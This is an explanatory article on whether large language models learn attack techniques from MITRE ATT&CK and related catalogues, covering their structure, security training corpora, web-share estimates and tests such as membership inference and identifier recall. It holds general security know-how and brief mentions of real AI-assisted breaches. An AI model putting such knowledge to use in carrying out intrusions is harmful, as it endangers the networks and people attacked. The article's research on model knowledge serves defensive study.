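# Do large language models learn attack techniques from public security frameworks such as MITRE's?

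## What are the public attack frameworks, and what would it mean for a model to learn from them?

MITRE ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques and Common Knowledge) is a free public catalogue of how attackers break into computer networks and what they do once inside. MITRE, an American not-for-profit corporation, maintains it, and security teams in companies and governments use its vocabulary to describe attacks and check their own defences. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the public web. ATT&CK is on the public web, as are many detailed accounts of real break-ins. Whether models learn attack techniques from these texts is at least three separate questions, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

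### What ATT&CK contains

*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the project's own account of its design, traces the catalogue to FMX, a research environment that MITRE set up in 2010 on a working part of its own corporate network. Researchers there assumed that an intruder had already got in, and tested how quickly they could notice. One team imitated real groups of attackers, while another searched the monitoring data for signs of the intrusion. Both teams needed the same list of what real attackers do, and MITRE drew up the first one in September 2013, mostly for Windows networks. MITRE published the catalogue in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. It added Linux and macOS in 2017, along with a separate catalogue for mobile devices, then cloud services in 2019 and industrial control systems in 2020.

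Four terms describe the framework's structure. Phishing, a technique with the identifier T1566, is a convenient example because most email users have encountered it.

- A tactic is what the attacker wants at a given stage. Phishing comes under the tactic Initial Access: the attacker wants a way in.
- A technique is a general way of getting it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* put the difference as "why" against "how".
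- A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. Phishing has four, which MITRE's *Spearphishing Voice* lists as Spearphishing Attachment, Spearphishing Link, Spearphishing via Service and Spearphishing Voice (the last of these happens over the phone).
- A procedure is the specific way in which a particular attacker carried out a technique. One of those in MITRE's *Phishing* (2020) concerns Royal, a family of ransomware: its operators sent emails that lured victims into calling a phone number.

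A single procedure can involve several techniques. The tactics have no fixed order, and MITRE notes that an intrusion may not include all of them, so the catalogue is more a reference list than a plan of attack.

MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) describe version 20 of ATT&CK, the current release, which came out on 13 October 2026. ATT&CK for Enterprise, which covers ordinary company networks and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The catalogues for mobile devices and industrial control systems have 78 techniques each. Together, the three catalogues have entries on 182 attacker groups, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns, including an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

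MITRE releases a new version of ATT&CK twice a year, sometimes changing its structure as well as its contents. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, version 19 split the Defense Evasion tactic into two new ones, Stealth and Defense Impairment. MITRE also keeps older versions of the website and lists them in its *Version History*. A large collection of web pages could therefore contain several conflicting editions of ATT&CK.

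Defenders use ATT&CK in several ways. A company can pick a group that attacks similar firms, look up the techniques MITRE has recorded for that group, and have its own staff imitate them to see whether any alarm goes off. It can also check the list for techniques it has no way to detect, or compare two security products against the list before buying one. Analysts use the identifiers as a shared shorthand. For instance, Guru, Moix and Klein spent a year at the AI company Anthropic investigating real cases in which attackers had used AI, then sorted them by ATT&CK technique in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

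Strom and colleagues warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist, partly because some of what it lists is ordinary behaviour. For example, it lists looking up a computer's network settings as a technique because intruders do it to get their bearings, but support staff also do it for good reasons. There would be little reason to worry if a model learned this from ATT&CK. Techniques vary greatly in how much a reader gains by knowing about them, which is one reason to be careful with claims that a model "knows" a certain number of them.

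### Where the catalogue gets its material, and what else is public

MITRE compiles ATT&CK mainly from public reports of real incidents, picking out the behaviour that recurs. Strom and colleagues also list conference talks, blogs, social media, open-source code and malware samples as sources. They take some account of incidents that never became public, which they estimate are the vast majority. Most of the facts in ATT&CK were already on the web, often in more detail, before MITRE summarised them. If a developer removed every page of MITRE's site from a model's training data, the data could still contain most of the same facts in the original reports.

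Several other catalogues exist alongside ATT&CK, and their names are easy to confuse. Suppose a website's login form passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database, so that a visitor can insert their own instructions.

The underlying mistake is called a weakness, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists such mistakes. MITRE runs the list, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it. It covered only software until version 4.0 added hardware, according to CISA's *New CWE List of Common Security Weaknesses* (2020). MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) dates the latest version, 5.0, to 28 October 2026.

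If the faulty form is part of a product that many companies have installed, the flaw in that product is a vulnerability and should get a record in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The catalogue has one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. CISA puts the total number of records in the hundreds of thousands and says more than 460 organisations are entitled to assign CVE numbers.

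SQL injection, the general method of exploiting the mistake, is an attack pattern. Another MITRE catalogue, the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC), covers attack patterns and lists 559 of them in *CAPEC List Version 3.9*. MITRE's *ATT&CK Comparison* distinguishes the two catalogues by purpose, with CAPEC meant for people who build and test applications and ATT&CK for people who defend networks. ATT&CK would classify the same event as Exploit Public-Facing Application, which is one way of getting in, and it also covers the many things an intruder might do before and after.

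The narrative sources are less tidy but usually contain more detail about what happened. Government agencies publish advisories about current threats. In an analyst note on the BazaCall phishing campaign, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes emails that warned of an expiring trial subscription and a coming card charge. The emails contained no link or attachment, only a number to call. Security companies publish write-ups of intrusions they have investigated, and victims occasionally publish their own. The references under MITRE's entry for Phishing include a CISA advisory on Royal, reports from Microsoft and the security companies Mandiant and Cybereason, and an affidavit from the US Department of Justice.

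The best-known public test repository is probably Atomic Red Team, a collection of small tests, sorted by ATT&CK identifier, that defenders run on their own machines to see whether their monitoring detects a given technique. Both these tests and public databases of exploits (programs that take advantage of a particular vulnerability) contain working code, which ATT&CK's general descriptions mostly lack. But Strom and colleagues observe that an exploit database gives little idea of when an exploit could be used or how difficult it would be to use. They place ATT&CK at a middle level, below broad models such as the Cyber Kill Chain, in which the defence company Lockheed Martin divides an attack into ordered phases, and above the exploits and malware themselves. The claim that a model has learned "from public security texts" means different things depending on which of these levels the texts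 belong to.

### How text gets into a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers assemble a training corpus of text and code containing trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is much larger when the model gave nearly all the probability to a wrong token than when it spread the probability across several. If the text reads "T1566 is the identifier for" and the next word is "Phishing", the adjustment slightly strengthens that association.

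Most of a model's stored knowledge, meaning what it can state without being given a source, comes from repeating this process over the whole corpus. Whatever the model keeps of a page is spread across the same numbers that encode everything else, not stored as a separate document it can look up. It may reproduce a sentence word for word if thousands of sites repeat it, but keep almost nothing of a page that appeared once.

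Developers can then do continued pretraining, which trains the finished model in the same way on text from one field, such as a few million pages about security. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples, usually questions with good answers. It changes how the model responds more than how many facts it stores, although it can add facts too. Developers also use fine-tuning to train models to decline certain requests, so a model that refuses to discuss a technique during a test may still know it very well. Recent models often also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. The model can learn skills this way that no document in its training data spelled out.

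Retrieval works differently from all of these. A person, or software such as a search tool, adds documents to the model's input along with the question. The model's internal numbers don't change, so it retains nothing from the documents after the conversation ends.

The split of Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment shows the difference between knowledge stored in training and text a model reads when answering. A model's corpus contains little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff, so a model with a 2025 cutoff could at best have learned the old list of tactics. If a user asks for the current list without giving it any help, it will probably name Defense Evasion, which ATT&CK for Enterprise no longer has. With the October 2026 release in front of it, the same model can copy out Stealth and Defense Impairment correctly, but that answer is no evidence about what it learned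 in training. Removing security texts from a corpus would affect only stored knowledge, since a model with web access could still fetch the pages.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

"The model learned this from ATT&CK" can mean that the text was in the training corpus, that the model retained it, or that the model can act on it. People easily confuse these meanings, especially in headlines.

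To find out whether a text was in a model's training corpus, one has to search the corpus or rely on the developer's documentation. Talking to the model is not a full substitute. To test whether the model retained the text, one asks it questions without showing any source and with search tools switched off. The questions must be ones that general knowledge or lucky guessing would not get right. A model could guess that a fraudulent email counts as phishing, but ATT&CK's identifier for phishing, T1566, is arbitrary, so a model that produces it has almost certainly been trained on ATT&CK or some text that cites it.

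Testing the claim about action requires watching the model act. Testers give it tools and let it work in repeated steps, seeing the result of each. A model set up this way is called an agent. They put the agent on a cyber range, a closed practice network where an attack harms nobody, and record how far it gets. A good score on a written quiz about ATT&CK is evidence of retention, but not of the ability to carry out an attack.

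The first claim can be true even if the third is false. Among the procedures under Phishing, MITRE records that a group called Sea Turtle used spearphishing (phishing aimed at chosen targets) to gain initial access to its victims. Suppose this sentence was in a model's training corpus and the model can recall how Sea Turtle got in. To carry out such an attack, the model would still have to choose a person, write a message that person would believe, get it past the mail filter, and notice if nobody answered and change its approach. The sentence doesn't explain how to do any of this, and a model could be trained on every entry in the catalogue and still fail at each step.

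A model trained without any ATT&CK text might still do well on a cyber range because it had learned how networks work from manuals, source code and administrators' forums, or because it had practised during reinforcement learning. Its success would show that it can attack, but not whether the frameworks contributed. The ideal test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included the frameworks.

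## Are these texts in the data that models are trained on?

Some models were certainly trained on ATT&CK, because their developers deliberately included it and published a list of the data they used. These are mostly small models made for security work. The evidence is weaker for the large general models that most people use. The companies behind the best-known ones keep their training data private, so outsiders have to rely on what those companies disclose and on what open copies of the web contain. Researchers have found billions of tokens of security writing in those copies, which makes it very likely that they contain ATT&CK too.

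### Corpora that include ATT&CK on purpose

Trend Micro, a security company, released one of the first large public corpora of security text. *PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was assembled. One part, Primus-Seed, contains about 191 million tokens from hand-picked sources. MITRE's material makes up 3,432 of its documents and 2,435,118 of its tokens, or 1.3% of the tokens.

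The researchers took this text from data files that MITRE publishes for ATT&CK, rather than from its web pages. The files are in a format called STIX, which security products use to exchange information about threats, and a free tool converted them into readable text. Yu and colleagues then used the corpus for continued pretraining of a version of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the text is known to be in that one model's training data.

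Two similar projects followed in 2026. One of them, *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026), counts 1,655 documents from ATT&CK, with about 8.0 million tokens, plus 589 documents from CAPEC and 1,346 from CWE, two other MITRE catalogues. MITRE's October 2026 release of ATT&CK has roughly 1,900 entries, counting Enterprise techniques and sub-techniques and all groups, software and campaigns. If each RedSage document corresponds to one entry, the 2025 copy that Suryanto and colleagues used must cover most of the catalogue. They also added the MITRE and company-website portions of Primus-Seed, so their corpus probably contains much of ATT&CK twice.

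The other project is a pair of models from the company Dream. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) started with 64.7 million tokens of hand-picked text, of which 7.0 million, or 11%, came from MITRE. They had another language model rewrite each document as a paraphrase, as a blog post or textbook chapter, as short questions with answers, and as an explanation of the identifiers and scores in it. They trained on these rewrites rather than the original pages. The rewrites came to about 936 million tokens, more than fourteen times the original. A search of this training data for a sentence from ATT&CK could easily find nothing, even though the content appears many times in different wording.

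| Corpus | All hand-picked text | MITRE material | Nearest category to incident write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMUS (2025) | 191 million tokens | 3,432 documents, 2.4 million tokens | Blogs and news: 2,946 documents, 9.8 million tokens |
| RedSage (2026) | 850 million tokens | 3,590 documents, 10.0 million tokens | News: 13,959 documents, 20.0 million tokens |
| MiST (2026) | 65 million tokens | 2,182 documents, 7.0 million tokens | Security reports: 3,506 documents, 8.6 million tokens |

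The RedSage row adds ATT&CK, CAPEC and CWE together and leaves out the second copy that came with Primus-Seed. The rows are only roughly comparable because the teams counted tokens and divided the material into documents differently. Suryanto and colleagues used the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) from OpenAI's old GPT-2, while Ovadia and colleagues used the one from Alibaba's newer Qwen3. A MITRE document in PRIMUS averages about 710 tokens, and an ATT&CK document in RedSage about 4,800.

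Incident write-ups are harder to count, because none of the three corpora has a category just for them. PRIMUS has 11,317 items labelled "reports", but they average 83 tokens, or a sentence or two of summary. Fuller accounts are probably among the blogs and news, and among 65.8 million tokens from security companies' websites, which also include product descriptions and FAQs. RedSage has 596 "write-ups", but these are solutions to capture-the-flag exercises, in which people break into deliberately vulnerable practice systems. MiST's security reports look like the closest match, averaging about 2,460 tokens, the length of an article. All three corpora almost certainly contain accounts of real attacks, but nobody has published how many.

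Other security corpora are larger, but less detail is available about their contents. In a survey of earlier work, *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) lists 5.1 billion tokens for Foundation-Sec-8B, a model from the network equipment company Cisco, and 13 billion tokens of text for a smaller model, SecureBERT 2.0. Suryanto and colleagues note that Cisco has not released its dataset. The dataset probably includes ATT&CK, but this is a guess based on its topic and size, whereas itemised lists are available for PRIMUS, RedSage and MiST.

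All of these projects also started from a model that another company had already pretrained, or used data from such a model. The pretraining data for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 may already have included ATT&CK before the security researchers added it. How likely that is depends on the kind of data that general models are trained on.

### How much of the web is about security

General models learn mostly from copies of the web. The non-profit Common Crawl regularly collects such copies and publishes them for free, and FineWeb is a cleaned-up English version for training language models. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* dataset page lists more than 18.5 trillion tokens, up from an initial 15 trillion.

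Yu and colleagues searched FineWeb for security text. They first trained a classifier, a small model that only sorts texts into categories. They used Primus-Seed, including the MITRE documents, as examples of security text, and ten times as many random texts from FineWeb as examples of everything else. The classifier then scored every text in FineWeb between 0 and 1, and the team kept those that scored above 0.003.

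The researchers set the cutoff at a score of just 0.003 because they wanted as much text as they could get while keeping most of it on topic. To choose it, they grouped the texts into bands by score, drew 50 from each band, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each one was about security. According to Trend Micro's *Primus-FineWeb*, the page that accompanies the dataset, GPT-4o judged fewer than half of the texts to be about security once the score dropped below 0.003.

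The search produced 15.3 billion tokens from about 20 million documents. Many of these were copies, because FineWeb's makers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stayed online for years can appear once for every time Common Crawl visited it. Yu and colleagues removed documents that were at least about 75% similar to another, which left 2.57 billion tokens, so each passage had appeared about six times on average. The 2.57 billion figure is a better estimate of how much distinct security writing FineWeb contains, but the 15.3 billion figure matters more for a model trained on FineWeb as it stands, because every copy is another chance to learn the same text.

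Neither number is an exact count of security text. Only 1.21 billion of the 15.3 billion tokens scored above 0.9, and only 0.23 billion of those remained after removing duplicates. Almost half the texts near the cut-off for inclusion were about something else. The classifier also scored some security texts below 0.003, so the total omits them. Judging from samples of only 50, the loose cut-off probably lets in more unrelated text than it leaves out security text.

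Suryanto and colleagues ran their own search over 104 FineWeb crawls from 2013 to 2024, totaling 17.2 trillion tokens. Their classifier picked out 89.8 billion tokens, almost six times as many as the loose search in PRIMUS found. Dividing each result by the size of FineWeb gives the following shares, before removing duplicates.

| Search | Security tokens | Size of FineWeb | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
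| PRIMUS, score above 0.9 | 1.21 billion | 15 trillion | 0.008% |
| PRIMUS, score above 0.003 | 15.3 billion | 15 trillion | 0.10% |
| RedSage | 89.8 billion | 17.2 trillion | 0.52% |

With the newer FineWeb total of 18.5 trillion tokens, the two PRIMUS shares would be about 0.007% and 0.08%. Suryanto and colleagues give 0.77% at one point for their own search, but their totals match the 0.52% in their summary table instead.

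The highest estimate is more than sixty times the lowest, probably mostly because the teams counted different things as security. The examples for RedSage's classifier came from Reddit, the question site StackExchange and the paper archive arXiv, with labels based on forum categories, tags and keywords. A forum post about a forgotten password might well count as security under those labels, though it looks little like a MITRE document. About 94% of the texts the classifier flagged in a test set were correct. But security text is surely much rarer on the open web than in a test set made to contain it, and the rarer it is, the larger the share of flagged texts that are false alarms. A tenth of a percent is a reasonable round figure, but the true one could be much higher or lower.

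That is a small share of a very large corpus. One copy of ATT&CK, at RedSage's count of 8.0 million tokens, would be about one token in every two million of FineWeb, whereas MITRE's material made up a ninth of the text that Ovadia and colleagues started from. A model trained on FineWeb and one trained from Ovadia and colleagues' text could both truthfully be described as "trained on ATT&CK".

A third search used links instead of words. Mahara (2025), in *Cybersecurity Data Extraction from Common Crawl*, built a corpus called Alpha-Root from Common Crawl's web graph, a map of which websites link to which others. The graph has more than 100 million domains and 1.8 billion links. Mahara used the Leiden algorithm to divide it into communities, which are roughly groups of sites with many more links among themselves than they would have if the same number of links were placed at random. Mahara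 then used a list of known security sites to identify the relevant community.

Common Crawl's index listed 72.8 million page addresses on the domains in that community. Downloading them all was too slow, so Mahara kept only the pages that were also in FineWeb-Edu, a part of FineWeb that its makers selected for educational value. This left about 2.87 million pages (3.3 million in the paper's overview) with 3 billion tokens, or 714 million tokens after removing duplicates. Suryanto and colleagues put FineWeb-Edu at 1.3 trillion tokens, so the 3 billion tokens are about 0.2% of it.

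Alpha-Root contains whatever those sites published, including any pages unrelated to attacks, and it misses security articles on general news sites. But it doesn't rely on a classifier to recognize security writing, so it is a useful check that it also comes out at a fraction of a percent. About 96% of the page addresses on security sites were not in FineWeb-Edu, which shows how much selection can remove. Most of a site's pages may be missing from a particular training corpus even if the site is well known, heavily linked and fully crawled.

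### Looking for MITRE's own pages

These totals each cover a topic or a group of sites, so they don't show whether attack.mitre.org is in the data. Anyone could check this directly, because FineWeb keeps the web address of every page. Mahara used these addresses to match a list of its own against FineWeb-Edu. Counting the addresses that begin with attack.mitre.org, and sorting them by crawl date, would show which ATT&CK pages are in FineWeb and from which years.

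The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so one can search it for a distinctive sentence from ATT&CK. A text search would find copies on other websites that a search by address would miss, but it would miss pages that MITRE later reworded unless one also searched for the old wording. A match from either search would prove that models trained on that corpus had these pages in their training data. For any other model, it would only show that a typical way of collecting web data picks these pages up.

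Even without such a count, there is good circumstantial evidence that FineWeb includes ATT&CK pages. ATT&CK has been public since May 2015, and most of FineWeb's 104 crawls are later than that, so Common Crawl had dozens of opportunities to visit it. Crawlers find pages by following links, and security companies often link to ATT&CK. Even the strict search in PRIMUS found about 2 million security documents in FineWeb, and it would be surprising if none came from such a well-known catalogue of attacker behaviour.

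It is much less clear how complete the coverage is and which of ATT&CK's many editions it represents. Suryanto and colleagues found that security text grows steadily from older crawls to newer ones, so recent editions may be better represented. But their copy of FineWeb ends with crawls from December 2024, so it cannot include either of the 2026 editions.

### How copies get in, and what keeps pages out

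Besides MITRE's website, ATT&CK text is available in the files that Yu and colleagues used. MITRE keeps these files in a public repository on GitHub, where programmers share code, so the files could also enter a corpus collected mainly to teach a model programming. Suryanto and colleagues also worked from downloadable files instead of scraping the website.

A corpus may contain both the reports that MITRE drew on and later ones that cite ATT&CK, since security companies often end a write-up with a table of the techniques they observed. In Primus-Seed, text from security companies' websites has 27 times as many tokens as the MITRE documents. Primus-Seed also includes material from Trend Micro's own threat experts, who drew on ATT&CK, CAPEC, CVE and CWE as well as government advisories, underground forums and honeypots (decoy systems set up to attract attackers). This material contains no pages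 copied from MITRE, but it must contain a good deal of what MITRE wrote.

Attack techniques also reach training data through Wikipedia, which almost every general corpus includes. Yu and colleagues started from its "Computer Security" category and followed the subcategories down, using GPT-4o to select the relevant ones. They collected 6,636 articles from 375 categories. These articles are more likely to cover famous attacks and general methods than the hundreds of obscure sub-techniques in ATT&CK.

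People have also made copies specifically for training. Hugging Face hosts several versions of ATT&CK that volunteers have rearranged, for example as questions about a technique with MITRE's description as the answer. Some versions mix current techniques with ones that MITRE has retired. Several well-known multiple-choice tests of security knowledge also take their questions from MITRE's catalogues, and a developer who scrapes the web can pick up those questions. Ovadia and colleagues checked their training data for any run of thirteen words that also appeared in their test materials. They removed about 3.8% of the samples, and most of those removed came from rewritten MITRE and CVE documents.

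Text written by other models may be the fastest-growing route for these frameworks into training data. Suryanto and colleagues used a Llama model to turn their hand-picked sources into 266,180 conversations between a user and a security expert. About 40,000 of these came from 3,715 documents from MITRE and OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security. They published the conversations, so other developers can train on them without downloading ATT&CK.

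Because of all these copies, it would be very hard to build a corpus from the open web that contained nothing from ATT&CK. But the filters that developers apply to web pages could greatly affect which parts of ATT&CK remain.

The clearest example of a filter that removes security text comes from C4, an older web corpus used to train models such as the first Llama. To exclude program code, its makers removed every page that contained a curly bracket, a character common in code and rare in ordinary writing. This rule removes an incident write-up that quotes a few lines of the attackers' script containing curly brackets, but keeps a journalist's summary of the same incident. It would also remove MITRE's entire catalogue in STIX format, which uses curly brackets throughout. A corpus filtered this way could contain many descriptions of what attackers did and far fewer of the technical reports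 behind them.

Two of C4's other rules apply to single lines. One removes lines that don't end in a punctuation mark, which gets rid of menus and buttons. On an ATT&CK page, it would probably also remove the line that gives the technique's identifier, along with most headings and tables, but leave the paragraphs of description. A model trained on the result could learn what phishing is from MITRE's page without learning that its identifier is T1566. The other rule removes lines that mention JavaScript, because many websites ask visitors to switch it on. It would also remove lines about how attackers use JavaScript.

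Yu and colleagues evidently saw the problem. They cleaned Primus-Seed with C4's rules but switched off the ones on curly brackets and final punctuation, keeping the JavaScript rule. They also removed texts that were too improbable according to a simple statistical model built from English Wikipedia. This is a common way to catch garbled text, but such a model also assigns low probabilities to logs, lists of file names and other raw evidence from an intrusion. They seem to have been aware of this too, since they set a separate limit for each source after looking at samples by hand. A developer filtering trillions of tokens can't check security pages that closely.

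### Models whose developers keep the data private

None of this directly shows what is in the training data of GPT, Claude or Gemini. Their developers generally describe the data in broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed material and text written by other models. A phrase like "publicly available web data" could describe a corpus that contains every page of ATT&CK or none of them.

Companies are no more open about the training data of models they sell specifically for security. Suryanto and colleagues compared the training data of several security models and found no published figures for Sec-Gemini, Google's experimental one. Sec-Gemini also has access to live threat intelligence when it answers, so its answers are poor evidence of what Google trained it on. Mayoral-Vilches describes the later training of the newest models with strong hacking abilities as "opaque", and that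 training need not involve public texts. Mayoral-Vilches also presents a dataset of 230,935 logs of sessions in which people used language models for security work, but only partner organisations and selected customers can get it.

The EU AI Act may make some of this public, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under the European Commission's template, developers list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content collected from them, and small companies give a shorter list. Most domains contribute only a few pages to a crawl, while mitre.org has thousands, so it could plausibly be listed.

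If a summary did name mitre.org, that would be much better evidence than a guess based on FineWeb. It still wouldn't show which MITRE material was collected, because the domain hosts ATT&CK, CAPEC and CWE as well as work unrelated to hacking. If the summary didn't name mitre.org, we could conclude even less, because the domain could have fallen just below the cut-off, and the developer could have collected the same facts from GitHub, Wikipedia and security blogs.

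A large general model with no such disclosure was very probably trained on ATT&CK in some form. Its developer collects at least as much of the web as FineWeb does, and the material is spread over so many sites that ordinary collection would be bound to pick some of it up. The main exception would be a model whose developer deliberately removed security text. The classifiers that Yu and colleagues and Suryanto and colleagues used to find such text would work just as well for removing it. But this would also remove what the model needs to help defenders, and a cut-off loose enough to catch nearly all security text would take out a great deal of ordinary writing about computers.

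## What do a model's own answers reveal?

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of GPT, Claude or Gemini, but they can question the models and look for answers that only training on a particular text would explain. Some methods of doing this provide much stronger evidence than others. All of them are better at showing that a model was trained on a text than that it wasn't, because questions can recover only a small part of a model's training corpus.

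### Continuing a passage word for word

The simplest method is to give a model the beginning of a passage and compare its continuation with the original. If a tester enters the first paragraph of an incident write-up and the model produces the next fifty words exactly, including dates and file names, the write-up or a copy of it was almost certainly in the training corpus, since the model could hardly have produced those words otherwise.

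ATT&CK's technique descriptions are poorly suited to this test because their wording is so repetitive. *LADE*, a 2026 paper by Gwak, Strier and colleagues on detecting attacks with language models, reprints two of them. The description of Create Account begins "Adversaries may create an account to maintain access to victim systems," and that of its sub-technique Local Account begins with the same sentence, except that "an account" becomes "a local account". A model trained only on the first description could complete the opening of the second. Sentences about what a named group did to its victims make a better test, since a model can't predict them from the usual wording.

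A tester can also try passages that MITRE published after the model's knowledge cutoff. If the model continues those as well as it continues older passages, it is predicting from MITRE's style, and the test does not show whether it memorized the older ones.

A model's failure to recite MITRE's text is weak evidence that it wasn't trained on that text, because models memorise few passages word for word and developers often train chatbots not to recite long stretches of published text. MITRE also rewords its pages, so a tester might mark a model wrong for perfectly reproducing an old version.

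### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training corpus without requiring the model to recite it. The tester gives the model the complete text and judges from the probability the model assigns to each token.

A well-known version is called Min-K%. It looks only at the tokens the model found least likely. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model considers very improbable, and training on the text makes those words less improbable. For a text x, let E be the K% of its tokens with the lowest probabilities (K is often 20). The score is the average of their logarithms:

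Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens xᵢ in E

Here |E| is the number of tokens in E, and p is the probability the model assigned to a token given the tokens before it. In a sentence of ten tokens with K at 20, only the two least likely tokens count. If their probabilities are 0.001 and 0.01, the natural logarithms are −6.9 and −4.6, and the score is about −5.8. If they are 0.05 and 0.1, the score is about −2.6. The higher score suggests that the text was in the model's training corpus. To choose a threshold between the two scores, the tester needs some texts that were definitely in the corpus and some that definitely weren't.

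The method did fairly well at first, on Wikipedia articles about events from before and after the models' training. But articles about different years differ in their names, dates and topics, so a test can tell them apart without detecting any memory. Later researchers used models with public training data and drew texts from inside and outside that data from the same sources and period. Min-K% and similar tests then did little better than chance in most cases.

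One reason is that training typically goes through most of a large model's corpus only about once, so a single page changes the probabilities very little. Another is that seen and unseen text are hard to separate, because a page that was never in the corpus may share most of its sentences with one that was. Both problems apply to ATT&CK, which has many editions and near-identical openings. Averaging over hundreds of pages would reduce random error, but it wouldn't remove the effect of comparing old pages with new ones. Outsiders often can't run the test at all, because the companies that sell access to the best-known models mostly don't reveal the probability of every token in user-supplied text.

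### Asking for identifiers

ATT&CK's arbitrary identifiers allow a much cleaner test. MITRE's October 2026 release has 706 of them for Enterprise techniques and sub-techniques. A tester could draw 50 at random, switch off the model's search tools, and ask for the official name of each.

A model that picked one of the 706 names at random would be right 0.14% of the time. In a test of 50, it would usually get none right, and it would get two or more right in only about one test in 400. The probability of getting 45 right is around 10⁻¹²², so a model that does so was trained on text that pairs the identifiers with the names. If the 50 were a fair sample, that model would probably give the correct name for between 78% and 97% of all 706 identifiers.

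This doesn't show which page the pairings came from, because many other sites repeat them. A model could get a perfect score even if its training data included no pages from MITRE's website.

Comparing a model's score with random guessing also slightly overstates what the model knows, because a sub-technique's identifier includes its parent's. A model that knows T1566 is Phishing has only four names to choose from for T1566.004. Testing only the 227 main techniques avoids this problem, and a random guess is still right just 0.44% of the time.

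A score of zero is harder to interpret. *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026) reports a score of zero on 50 identifiers left out of a model's fine-tuning. If the true share of known identifiers were 5.8%, a sample of 50 would still contain none of them one time in twenty, so the 95% upper bound is about 6%, and the model could still know about 40 of the 706. It could also have been trained on every description in the catalogue after a filter like C4's had removed the lines with the identifiers. A zero is therefore decent evidence that the model didn't retain the numbers, but very weak evidence about whether it knows the techniques.

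A model may also correctly name a technique from its number but fail to give the number from the name, since training strengthens the order in which the two usually appear. A careful tester would ask both ways and include some numbers MITRE has never assigned, to see whether the model makes up names for them.

### Comparing old techniques with new ones

MITRE dates its releases, so a tester can compare techniques added before a model's knowledge cutoff with those added after it. Suppose the model names 45 of 50 older identifiers and none of 50 newer ones, with the same wording and settings. Lucky guessing or a search tool left on by accident would have helped with both groups, so training is the obvious explanation for the difference.

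Old identifiers in a model's answers can show roughly when its training text was written. Spearphishing Attachment was T1193 until MITRE reorganised the catalogue in 2020 and renumbered it T1566.001. A model that answers T1193 must have been trained on text that uses the older numbering. That outdated answer is better evidence of exposure than a correct description of the technique would be.

The comparison has weaknesses. Older techniques have had years to accumulate mentions across the web, so a model may also do badly on techniques added shortly before its cutoff. MITRE can add an entry for something attackers have done for a decade, in which case the behaviour was in the corpus long before the identifier existed. The older and newer techniques may also differ in difficulty.

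Published comparisons of this kind have been inconclusive. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests on threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods), includes a test in which models match descriptions of malware to ATT&CK techniques. It covers 30 pieces of malware reported before 2024 and 30 reported in 2024, after the cutoffs of the models tested. According to a later summary in *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, by Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, the models did better overall on the older malware, though Google's Gemini 1.5 did better on the newer malware. The differences were generally insignificant. With 30 items in each group, only a large difference would have stood out.

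Al Haddad and colleagues ran a bigger comparison, on software vulnerabilities instead of ATT&CK techniques. They gave three inexpensive commercial models 384 vulnerabilities, half published before all the models' cutoffs and half after, and asked four questions about each, such as whether attackers were already exploiting it. They scored the answers with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the right labels that the model finds). F1 is low whenever either one is low.

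The average score was 0.393 for the older vulnerabilities and 0.437 for the newer ones, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. The researchers suggest that outdated and conflicting reports in the training data confused the models about older vulnerabilities. This is possible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. The p-value was 0.075, and the test treated 144 averages as separate observations although they all came from the same three models and 384 vulnerabilities. For one of the four questions, the researchers set the right answer themselves by describing an imaginary organisation, so the training data could not have contained that answer.

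The models also received a description of each vulnerability, so their answers depended less on memory. A before-and-after comparison is most informative when the model can't answer without recalling something. Asking for the name that goes with an arbitrary number meets that condition much better than asking for a judgement about a text the tester supplies.

### Scores on written tests

The methods described so far test whether a model was exposed to a text. A larger body of work measures models' knowledge, usually to find out whether security analysts can rely on them.

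Fayyazi and Yang (2023) ran one of the first such tests in *On the Uses of Large Language Models to Interpret Ambiguous Cyberattack Descriptions*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, 618 descriptions from ATT&CK and asked which of its 14 tactics applied. They compared the answers with those of BERT and SecureBERT, two far smaller models that they had fine-tuned on labelled descriptions. The chatbots gave broad, imprecise answers, while the small models distinguished the tactics more clearly.

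An example from Fayyazi and Yang shows how memory can be mistaken for understanding. One description explains how an attacker gets a legitimate program to load malicious code. ATT&CK listed it under Persistence, Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion, though a sensible reader might choose Execution. A model that names exactly those three has probably memorized MITRE's classification, since the description alone hardly suggests them.

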